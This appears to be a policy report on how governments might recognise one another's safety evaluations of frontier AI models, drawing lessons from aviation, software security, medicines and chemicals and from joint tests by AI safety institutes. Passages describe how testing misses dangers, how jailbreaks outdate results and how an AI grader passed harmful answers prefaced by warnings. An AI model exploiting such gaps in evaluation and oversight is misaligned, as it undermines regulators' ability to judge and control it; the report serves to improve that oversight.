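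2. Canada accepts certificates from British bodies that it has approved by name. Such a body tests the model against Canada's requirements and certifies that it meets them.
3. Canada finds Britain's rules equivalent to its own. A model that complies with the British rules then counts as complying with the Canadian ones, although the two differ.
4. Canada accepts Britain's decision to release. Any model that the British government has cleared may go on sale in Canada.

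Each option hands over more of the five tasks that make up oversight.

| What Canada accepts | Tasks it hands over | Tasks it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Obtaining access, running the tests | Setting the standard, judging the results, acting |
| Certificates from named bodies | Obtaining access, running the tests, judging the results | Setting the standard, acting |
| Equivalent rules | Setting the standard, and usually access, testing and judging too | Acting |
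| The decision to release | All five | Usually an emergency power to withdraw the model |

For frontier models, only test data is readily available. The British institute already produces it but does not declare systems safe, so it is unlikely to issue certificates. Britain has no binding rules for these models that Canada could find equivalent, and no British authority clears them for release. The American position is similar. Anthropic itself decided to release Fable 5, so a country that accepted that decision would be trusting a company, not an American authority. China's regulator decides whether a chatbot may be released to the public, but its test reveals little about dangerous abilities.

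Declaring two similar sets of rules equivalent can also leave gaps. South Korea's duties begin at 10^26 training operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. If the EU declared the Korean rules equivalent, a Korean model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could enter Europe without its developer having had to assess the risks under either law.

Recognition can be one-sided. A country with no frontier developer and no laboratory has little to offer in return, but it can decide on its own to accept British or American results.

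### The steps of a recognition agreement

Suppose Canada and Britain want a formal agreement to accept each other's test results. The negotiators first settle which products and legal requirements it covers. This is fairly easy for a simple product like a toaster. For frontier models, the agreement would have to specify which dangers to test for, whether testers see the model without its safeguards, and how long a result stays valid. For example, Fable 5's new classifier made earlier tests of its safeguards out of date, but not earlier tests of the model without them.

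Each government then names the bodies that may test for the other's purposes and vouches for their competence. It usually relies on accreditation, a formal check that a laboratory or certifier can competently do particular kinds of work. Assessors from a national accreditation body examine the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, normally against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and repeat the assessment periodically.

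Accreditation bodies also check one another. Under an arrangement signed in 2000 through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), each member considers results from laboratories accredited by other members as reliable as results from laboratories it accredits itself. A manufacturer can therefore often avoid a second test abroad. However, the arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments, so a regulator can still insist on its own test.

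Accreditors could already check whether an AI testing laboratory keeps proper records, protects models from theft and is independent of the developer. They would find it much harder to check whether the laboratory's test for bioweapons risk works, because there is no agreed method to compare it with.

Accreditation alone rarely satisfies a cautious government, so the next step is a check by peers. Canadian specialists would visit the British laboratory and watch its staff work. Both sides might also test the same model separately and investigate any differences in their scores. The British and American institutes got some practice at this through their joint tests in 2024. These trials temporarily duplicate the work that recognition is supposed to save, and the parties would have to repeat them whenever the methods changed substantially.

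The agreement must also say what the parties send each other. A certificate alone is enough if Canada trusts the British judgement, but Canadian officials who want to judge for themselves need the full results and a description of how the testers got them. They also need a prompt warning if the British later find a mistake or a new jailbreak. The British institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, so it would probably need the developers' consent to pass on confidential findings.

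Finally, each party needs to be able to stop accepting the other's results. Canada would want the right to reject a single result, remove a laboratory from the list, or suspend the whole agreement. Agreements that grant such rights commonly require a government to give reasons and take the dispute to a joint committee. If Canada had to wait months for the committee, it could not respond to a sudden discovery. But if Canada could refuse results without giving a reason, developers would have to prepare for a second test anyway. A reasonable compromise would let Canada keep a model off sale immediately but require the government to justify the decision within a few weeks.

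An agreement between Canada and Britain could not guarantee either country access to the model. In September, the White House asked American developers to hold models back from the British institute. If Canada had been relying on British results then, it could have lost them because of a dispute it had no part in.

### Why Article 39 does not reach frontier models

The EU's AI Act provides for recognising foreign certificates. Its *Article 39* allows a body in a non-EU country to do the work of a "notified body" if the EU has an agreement with that country. Notified bodies are organisations that member states have approved to check products against EU law. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, including competence and independence from the companies it assesses, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". It would run the tests and judge the results, while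 the EU would still set the standard and have the power to act.

A recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, part of the law firm's guide to the Act, links this to the EU's commitments at the WTO. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, says in its own *Article 39* that the article has applied since 2 August 2025. The article has mattered little in practice so far, partly because the 2026 omnibus law postponed many of the duties that notified bodies would check.

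Those duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as some face-recognition systems. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies, because the Act leaves their evaluation to the developer and the AI Office. With an agreement in place, an American laboratory could certify a face-recognition system for sale in Europe, but not a general-purpose model such as Fable 5, because EU law has no certificate for these models. Before a treaty could cover them, the EU would have to create a certificate for them or another legal role for outside assessors.

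### What the Code of Practice allows instead

EU rules on outside evidence about frontier models are mostly in the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way for developers to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, caution that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

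The chapter makes only a weak commitment on international standards, which developers "may be able to rely on" to the extent that they cover its requirements. Developers could therefore use a common testing method in Europe and elsewhere, but it has yet to be written. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, European standards are expected in August 2027 or later, and the code fills the gap until then.

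The rules on outside evaluators are more useful. Besides doing their own tests, developers must normally bring in independent evaluators with expertise in the relevant danger and experience of testing models. The evaluators need proper information security and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. They may not depend on the developer financially or let it control their conclusions. The chapter does not require them to be European, accredited or approved by a government. METR and the British institute could presumably both qualify.

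Evaluators must also get enough time and access. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, but SecureBio had only four days with Astra. Where appropriate, access includes the version with the fewest safeguards. When the code came out, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry groups had called the outside assessments "burdensome".

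An early draft named the AI Office among the outside testers, according to The Decoder. In the final version, developers choose their evaluators and explain the choice to the AI Office. This makes it easier to use foreign expertise, but also lets a developer pick the qualified evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

Developers must send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on sale, although the office can accept parts of it up to 15 business days later. The report gives the evaluation results and explains how the testers ran and scored each test. It also describes their elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues require at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who did not run a test can then read what the model did and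 disagree with the score. The Model Report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

Evidence from foreign governments can also enter when developers list a model's risks. Developers must take account of relevant information from bodies such as the international network of testing institutes, provided the AI Office has endorsed the source for this purpose. The office could do so without a treaty. Developers must also normally give some independent evaluators free access after release, and may not usually delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Regulators in every country can then read the published findings.

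The code lets foreign test data into the European system without an agreement between governments, and the AI Office still makes its own judgement. But the code has some large gaps, one of which is that developers may redact their reports where national security law requires it. CAISI can test in classified facilities, so its most important findings might be redacted before they reach Brussels. The code also binds only companies that sign it. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone, and does not list Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

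Sending evidence out of Europe is harder. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement. Britain's institute is not a regulator, so it may not qualify. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who wrote the chapter urged the AI Office to do more abroad by working closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets and security.

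### Dividing the work between Brussels and London

A policy brief from Oxford considers how two authorities might share the work without merging. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, go through 15 activities of the AI Office and the British institute and suggest which parts the two should do jointly, align, tell each other about, or keep apart. They favour joint work when little of the information is sensitive and neither body can solve the problem alone. They favour separation when the information is secret, when cooperation would cost more than it is worth, or when the two sides have different priorities. These are their suggestions for five of the activities:

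| Activity | Do jointly | Align | Tell each other | Keep apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Tests after release | Who tests which systems | Testing tools | Tests that need sensitive information or model access |
| Interpreting results | Recognise each other's results | Regular meetings on what results mean | Each side's interpretation | Second interpretations where methods are uncertain |
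| Risk thresholds | Research on how to set them | Methods for setting and measuring them | Methods and research | Levels that suit domestic priorities |
| Incident reports | A common register | Definitions and reporting standards | Incidents reported at home | Highly sensitive cases |
| Standards | Harmonised safety standards | Support for applying them | News of each side's work | Guidance on domestic rules |

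When Thurnherr and colleagues published their brief in March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. They suggest that the institute might lead on new testing methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office standardises evaluations and fits them into regulation. They propose a memorandum of understanding as a first step.

The table's division is sensible, but it excludes many of the most important tests from mutual recognition. Pre-release tests that concern national security and tests that need sensitive access both fall under "keep apart". For frontier models, these include many of the tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the two bodies followed the table strictly, they would mostly recognise each other's less sensitive results. But the joint British and American tests suggest that close partners can cooperate despite secrecy.

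The two bodies' legal roles are a bigger obstacle. The AI Office can start proceedings that can lead to a fine, so developers might show the British institute less if it passed everything on to the Office. An agreement could let developers approve the transfer of each report, but they could then withhold the most damaging ones.

### One file for several regulators

A simpler approach is for the developer to give every regulator the same evidence. Christoph (2026) argues for this in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, an article in Tech Policy Press. He imagines a compliance team preparing its first Model Report for Europe, which it can write for the AI Office alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. If every country designs its own template, the team may end up preparing five different packages about the same model.

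Christoph wants each report to include a standard summary. It would list the version tested, the access the evaluators had, their elicitation and statistical methods, the hazards they covered and the known limitations. For attacks on the safeguards, it would also include who carried them out, for how long and under what constraints. A regulator in Japan or Australia could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold, and would need a new test only if it did not.

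Different tests can find different dangers, so a common form would do harm if it pushed everyone towards the same tests. Christoph answers that only the reporting has to be uniform, and evaluators can keep their own methods. This is mostly right, although a form with a fixed list of hazards could encourage developers to test for those and ignore the rest. An open field for unexpected findings would help a little.

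The code of practice already requires most of this information, so the main thing missing is a common layout. Christoph asked the AI Office to publish one before enforcement began in August 2026, along with minimum conditions for outside evaluators and a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. He concedes that there are few qualified evaluators. He also expects some countries with their own AI industries to prefer domestic testing, even if it costs more, because it builds local skills.

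Authorities can use a common file without a treaty, and they give up less control than they would by accepting a certificate, because each keeps its own standard, its own judgement and its power to act. But an authority that receives only the file has to trust that the testers were competent and reported honestly, so accreditation and peer checks would still be useful.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends a similar order, in which countries first exchange methods and test models together, then explore mutual recognition of results. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Because that figure combines three things, it is only a rough measure of how many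 countries are ready for recognition.

### How many agreements ten authorities would need

One common agreement could replace many agreements between pairs of authorities. If ten authorities all want to accept one another's results and negotiate in pairs, they need 45 agreements, and an eleventh authority would add ten more.

The common agreement has drawbacks. Its members must agree on a single set of terms, so the most reluctant government can delay the others or weaken the text. Two close allies can share secret results that they would never send to eight other governments. Under a common agreement, every member also depends on the weakest laboratory on the list, unless members can refuse particular laboratories.

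The figure of 45 also exaggerates the problem for frontier models, because few authorities can test them well. If only one of the ten did the testing and the others accepted its results, nine arrangements would be enough. If two did the testing and recognised each other's results, and the other eight accepted both, the number would be 17. For the next few years, governments would probably need something closer to these numbers than to a full network of agreements.

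### What recognition does to missed dangers

To illustrate the effect on safety, suppose each authority's test misses 20% of dangerous models, and authorities warn each other about any danger they find. If one authority tests and another accepts the result, 20 of every 100 dangerous models get through. If both test and their mistakes are independent, the second test misses 20% of the 20 models that the first one missed, so 4 get through. If both tests miss the same models, the second finds nothing new and 20 still get through.

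Real tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The share missed by both is 20% multiplied by the share of the first test's misses that the second also misses:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One test, which the other authority recognises | 20 |
| Two fully independent tests | 4 |
| Two tests, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 10 |
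| Two tests with identical blind spots | 20 |

Accepting another authority's evaluation therefore reduces safety a lot if a second test would have been different, but hardly at all if it would have repeated the first. A government that wants to keep its own laboratory should be able to explain what that laboratory does that others do not.

More testing also produces more false alarms. If two authorities run independent tests that each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and either authority can block a model everywhere, together they would block 19% of harmless models. Governments could reduce this by investigating disputed results before acting on them, though this would cause some delay.

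Duplicate testing also takes a lot of time and staff. If ten authorities tested a model one after another for 20 business days each, they would need 40 weeks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 12 weeks after Mythos 5. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay, but the developer would have to support ten teams at once, and ten organisations might have access to a model without its safeguards. There are also too few good testers. In the statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and described the market for people with the right skills as extremely tight.

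The benefits of repeating an evaluation shrink quickly. If the tests were fully independent, a third test would cut the number of dangerous models missed from 4 in 100 to 0.8 in 100. Seven more tests could catch at most that remaining 0.8. On these numbers, two or three teams using different methods would give nearly all the protection of ten, at less than a third of the cost.

Governments could therefore accept one another's routine measurements and run second tests only for the dangers where missing an unsafe model could do the most harm. The second team should design its own tests before it sees the first team's results, or it may overlook the same problems. Reassessing existing results takes much less work than testing again, because an official needs only the file and the expertise to read it. All ten authorities could do that, and they might catch a score that the testers had misread,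 but they would still miss any danger that neither team had tested for.

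## What recognition has done in aviation, software security, medicines and chemicals

Governments have accepted one another's safety work for decades. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Ursula von der Leyen offered aviation as a model for AI. According to the Croatian news site tportal, she said that we test aircraft before they take off, and that the United States and the EU could lead on AI as they do on aviation safety. Aviation is a good first case because it has both an excellent safety record and the best-known failure of one regulator relying on another.

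### Aviation: validating another authority's certificate

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's. To sell across the Atlantic, each company also needs the other agency's approval. An EU-US agreement, in force since 1 May 2011 according to European Sources Online, governs how the second agency gives that approval.

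Article 4 of the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community* obliges each side to accept the other's findings that a product complies, but not the other's standards. If a European rule is stricter than the American one, Boeing still has to meet it, but an FAA engineer may do the checking.

The second agency's approval is called validation. An annex to the treaty, the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, says that validation must rest "to the maximum extent practicable" on the first agency's tests and inspections. As amended, it also limits how much work the second agency may do:

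| What needs approval | What the second agency does |
|---|---|
| Most parts, repair designs and smaller design changes | Accepts the first agency's approval, with no new application |
| An aircraft type classed as "basic" | Spends at most 8 working hours on it and finishes within 20 working days |
| A project classed as "non-basic" | Does at most 25% of the work that full certification would take |
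| A factory's production system | Accepts the first agency's approval and issues none of its own |

The two agencies could agree to this because their rules were already similar and they had worked together for decades. They may take part in each other's internal quality checks, and they must pass on reports of failures and defects. Each side can still set its own level of protection and act immediately against a danger, provided it informs the other within 15 days. If talks about a disputed finding fail, either side can stop accepting such findings 30 days after giving written reasons.

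### What the 737 MAX accidents showed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate in the same month. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots of two aircraft lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

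EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains why the second check did not help. EASA had concentrated on the new features brought to its attention, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and nobody had adequately pointed out that MCAS was new or critical. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

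The FAA did not understand the system well either. After the crashes it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The panel also heard of undue pressure on some of these employees. Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive during development without updating all the certification documents, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

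Under the 2011 treaty, findings by such employees count as much as findings by the agency itself. EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, so neither agency caught Boeing's mistake, and the second approval of MCAS added little protection. A fuller European check in 2017 might also have missed the problem, since EASA's later reviewers already knew where to look.

EASA continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. EASA endorsed the order on the same day, and the aircraft kept flying. After the second crash, other regulators acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and EASA suspended flights on 12 March, a day before the FAA did.

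European regulators then examined the aircraft themselves. According to EASA (2020), about 20 of its experts spent about 20 months on the review. They audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, flew the aircraft, and ran failures in a simulator. They found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Some simulator results differed from Boeing's documents. EASA imposed limits of its own, including a ban on a demanding type of precision approach.

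EASA cleared the Boeing 737 Max on 27 January 2021, after the American, Brazilian and Canadian authorities but before the Chinese one. Its director, Patrick Ky, said in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) that the agency had done its own flight and simulator tests without relying on others. The one exception, according to a footnote in EASA's report, was a type of failure for which it relied partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

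Ky also told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, and that Europe would now be more independent. But neither side abandoned the agreement. The FAA also looked more closely at the next versions of Boeing's 737 MAX. When it approved the MAX 7 on 3 August, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. It certified the MAX 10 in October, according to Haynes (2026).

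Officials from the FAA and EASA told Shepardson, in *Les États-Unis et l'Europe sur le point d'approuver les Boeing 737 MAX*, that relations between the agencies soured after the crashes but have clearly improved. The agencies are working on an agreement to share data. In a joint letter on small aircraft, they also undertook to rely on each other more for low-risk projects so that they can concentrate on innovative and riskier ones. This is a sensible use of scarce engineers, but it depends on classifying risk correctly, which did not happen with MCAS.

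### Software security: recognition up to a ceiling

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what protection its product offers, a licensed laboratory checks the claim, and a national body issues a certificate. Around 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer can avoid a separate evaluation in each country.

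There are seven levels of assurance. Common Criteria India explains that a higher level means evaluators have verified the manufacturer's claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure. At level 2, evaluators test the product against a description of its design and try fairly simple attacks. At level 4 they also look at the source code, and at level 7 the manufacturer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design.

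The arrangement covers only the lower levels. Its 2000 version set the ceiling at level 4. The 2014 version lowered it to level 2, except for products evaluated under a collaborative profile, a set of requirements and tests that members wrote together for one type of product. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that members recognise a more demanding certificate only up to the ceiling. If German evaluators certify a chip at level 5 without such a profile, Japan has to accept the certificate only up to level 2.

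Members trust these certificates because they inspect one another. A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members observe its evaluations, and it faces further assessments later. Each member still decides which products its own agencies may buy. Under Article 3 of the arrangement, a member may also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product it would use to protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a government could accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in a tax office but reject it for the same firewall in a defence ministry.

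One reason states recognise each other's evaluations only up to a ceiling is that the cost of a missed flaw rises faster than the cost of a second evaluation. Suppose a second evaluation costs €500,000 and has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw that the first missed. It is worth doing if the flaw would cost more than €25 million (€500,000 divided by 0.02). The flaw would probably cost less than that in an ordinary office, but it could easily cost more in a network that carries military secrets.

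The results also become harder to compare. Two laboratories following the same checklist should reach the same answer, but a search for sophisticated attacks depends on the evaluators' skill and their knowledge of how to attack such products. Some of that knowledge is secret. The bodies that issue certificates can also have divided interests. The NSA runs the American scheme, and Canada's signals intelligence agency runs the Canadian one. A cautious government must consider that a foreign intelligence service might find a flaw and keep it for its own use.

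Countries that trust one another and share methods can recognise certificates at higher levels. Eleven European countries began recognising one another's security certificates in March 1998, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. A later version of their agreement recognised certificates above level 4 for a few types of product, including smart cards, where the certifying countries had shown the necessary expertise.

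Even a demanding evaluation can miss a serious flaw, so a high-level certificate is not a guarantee. In 2017 researchers showed that software in widely used chips from the German company Infineon produced encryption keys that attackers could work out. Evaluators had certified such chips at level 5. Estonia had put them in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until people updated them. Recognition continued after the flaw was found.

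### Medicines: 19 years from signature to first use

The EU and the United States signed a broad mutual recognition agreement in 1998. One annex covered inspections of the factories that make medicines. Inspectors check such things as cleanliness, equipment and record-keeping. Each side still decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, even when it accepts the other's inspection of the factory.

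The European Medicines Agency concedes in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) that the two sides never fully implemented the 1998 annex. They replaced it in 2017, through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), and recognition then spread in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2017 | The joint committee that manages the agreement adopts a new medicines annex |
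| June 2017 | The EU recognises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| 1 November 2017 | Recognition takes effect, with the FDA accepting inspectorates in eight EU countries |
| 11 July 2019 | The FDA accepts Slovakia, the last of the 28 member states |
| 30 May 2023 | Recognition extends to veterinary medicines, with 16 member states |
| 29 May 2026 | The FDA finishes assessing the EU's veterinary inspectorates |

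The delay had several causes. The EU could assess a single American agency, but the FDA had to assess a separate inspectorate in each member state, and the number of member states had grown from 15 in 1998 to 28 by 2013. American law was also an obstacle, because Congress did not expressly authorise the FDA to rely on foreign inspections by authorities it had found capable until 2012. The FDA also had little experience of relying on other inspectorates. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* describes the 2017 decision as the first time the FDA had recognised another country's inspectorate.

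Audits eventually gave both sides enough evidence. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the FDA took five years to assess the 28 national systems. The new annex also put some pressure on officials by setting a July 2019 deadline and, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*, allowing for termination. The FDA accepted the last inspectorate four days before the agreement was due to operate throughout the EU.

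Recognition now spares companies some repeated batch tests as well as repeated inspections. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest batches of human medicines that American manufacturers have already tested in the United States. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on some FDA inspections in countries outside the EU and the United States, after assessing each case. The working arrangement does not currently cover vaccines or plasma-derived medicines, although the annex allows the two sides to add them later. Either side can still inspect any factory in the other's territory if it sees an exceptional reason.

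Other parts of the 1998 agreement did worse. The annex on electrical safety depended on the US workplace safety regulator, which insisted on approving European laboratories through its own procedures, and the EU suspended the annex a few years later. The annex on medical devices never got past its trial phase. The annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference did take effect. Laboratories can measure a device's radio emissions in much the same way anywhere, and a mistake is more likely to disrupt a phone call than to cause a death.

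The medicines annex failed for nearly two decades without making anyone less safe, because American and European inspectors both kept visiting the same factories, which took some extra time and money. Aviation had the opposite problem, because EASA reduced its involvement in American projects faster than it gained grounds for trusting the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

### Chemicals: shared data and separate judgements

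The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a system in which governments give up less control. The OECD's *Legal Acts / Standards* records that in May 1981 its members decided that if one country tests a chemical according to common rules, the others must accept the data. The decision is binding. According to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*, all 38 members and seven other countries now take part.

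The common rules come in two parts. Test guidelines describe how to carry out particular tests, such as the one for skin irritation. The principles of good laboratory practice describe how a laboratory must plan, record and report its work. A Japanese regulator therefore cannot demand a second skin test just because the first one took place in Germany. But it can decide that the chemical is too dangerous for Japan, since the rules don't specify how much risk a country should accept. The EU, for instance, decided in 2004 to withdraw the weedkiller atrazine, which American farmers went on using.

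Good laboratory practice grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large private laboratory, had fabricated safety data on pesticides and other products. A jury convicted three of its former managers in 1983. In 1989 the OECD tightened its own system by limiting the duty to accept data to data from countries that inspect their laboratories and audit their studies, as the Government of Canada explains. Teams from other countries also evaluate each national inspection programme on site, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*. If inspectors find that a laboratory has broken the rules, regulators can reject its studies without leaving the system.

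The OECD estimates that its wider chemicals programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows that about two-thirds of the gross savings come from not repeating tests on new pesticides:

- Companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one costs €21.5 million, so testing them all once costs €236.5 million.
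- On average they sell each pesticide in 3.5 regions of the world. Without the system, they would have to satisfy regulators in 2.5 more regions after the first.
- Regulators in each of those regions would reject 35% of the data, and companies would have to produce it again.
- The avoided cost is €236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million a year.

The 35% figure is the weakest, because it comes from surveys of companies that benefit from the system. The OECD considers it conservative, since regulators would probably reject more of the data if every country had its own methods. If they rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, still far more than the programme's annual cost of €8.4 million. The programme also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in the testing of new industrial chemicals alone.

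### How well the comparison fits AI models

These regimes work partly because their products stay the same for a long time. A chemical does not change, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. A developer can freeze a frontier model's weights, so two laboratories can be certain that they are testing the same ones. The product on sale is less stable, as the change to Fable 5's classifier showed. A developer that released a new version every 12 weeks, the interval between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, could release about 20 in the five years that the FDA spent assessing European inspectorates.

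Governments could partly avoid this problem by recognising testers instead of individual models. The FDA assessed European inspectorates rather than every European factory, and its approval of them remains useful when a factory starts making a new drug. A similar assessment of the British AI Security Institute could outlast several generations of models, although governments would have to repeat it if the institute's methods changed a great deal.

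Agreed test methods are harder to find a substitute for. Evaluators of frontier models have nothing like the OECD's test guidelines, so governments bound to accept one another's data would have to accept results they could not properly compare. Under the Common Criteria, members recognise more when they have jointly written the tests for one type of product. AI testers could start small in the same way, by jointly writing tests for one well-defined danger, such as a model writing exploits for known software flaws.

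Aviation regulators also learn from a long record of accidents. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and investigators normally recover detailed data on what happened. AI developers can study their own logs and have begun to report incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But no AI model is known to have helped someone cause a mass-casualty biological attack, so nobody can check whether the tests for that danger predict it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that even in aviation, meeting every rule does not ensure safety when systems interact in unforeseen ways. That warning applies at least as strongly to AI agents with internet access.

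Von der Leyen's comparison also assumes that an American authority certifies frontier models, and none does. EASA can validate an American aircraft because the FAA has already certified it, and airlines cannot fly passengers without that certificate. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 was rather like Boeing certifying an aircraft without FAA oversight. Europe could copy the aviation agreement only after the United States had created a certifier, and it would still have to avoid relying on one that depended mainly on the developer.

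The chemicals system is the best fit for AI because it lets governments share evidence without agreeing on how much risk to accept. For now they would have to share it voluntarily, because they lack the common methods and laboratory inspections that justify the OECD's binding rule. A ceiling on recognition, like the one in the Common Criteria, would suit the most dangerous capabilities. Canada might use British measurements of how often a model complies with harmful requests, but run its own tests, or work with a small group of close allies, to find out whether the model could disable a power grid.

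Two parts of the aviation agreement would be useful straight away because neither needs a certifier: the duty to tell the other side about failures, and the right to act at once and explain within 15 days. The lesson of the 737 MAX for any second tester is to choose for itself what to examine. If British testers look only at the features that a developer describes as new, they could miss a hazard like MCAS in an AI system.

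## Why evaluation results do not yet carry from one authority to another

The OECD's chemicals system relies on shared test guidelines, so two laboratories that follow the same guideline should get similar results. Since 2024, members of the international network of testing institutes have been testing how far this holds for AI models. Their results have sometimes differed enough to change a verdict. Some of the differences came from mistakes, but others came from reasonable choices by the testers.

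### The first two joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public sets of questions. They chose easy, familiar tests because they were studying the process more than the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured a score of 96.4% and the Singaporean institute 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that the scores differed because their software extracted final answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

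The gap on a reading test, SQuAD2.0, was harder to remove. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The American team had spent extra time writing detailed instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the teams had made an error, but if a law had set the limit at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

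The second exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts asked for help with things such as crime, invasions of privacy and copyright violations. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and people from the member institutes graded them again in languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the AI model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

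The judge's most common mistake was passing answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, but the human grader failed it for helping.

Some disagreements had causes unrelated to the model, such as differences in copyright law. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help violate the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian graders noted that the copyright had expired there in 2016. In Britain, where protection lasts 20 years longer, the same help could still be a violation. A British and a Canadian authority could therefore grade the same answer differently and both be right.

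A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which made the review faster. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a system is safe or fit for release.

### The third exercise, on AI agents

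Nine members of the network took part in its third and largest exercise, published in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the United States did not take part, and it found no later published exercise by the network. The full report on the third exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two separate sets of tests.

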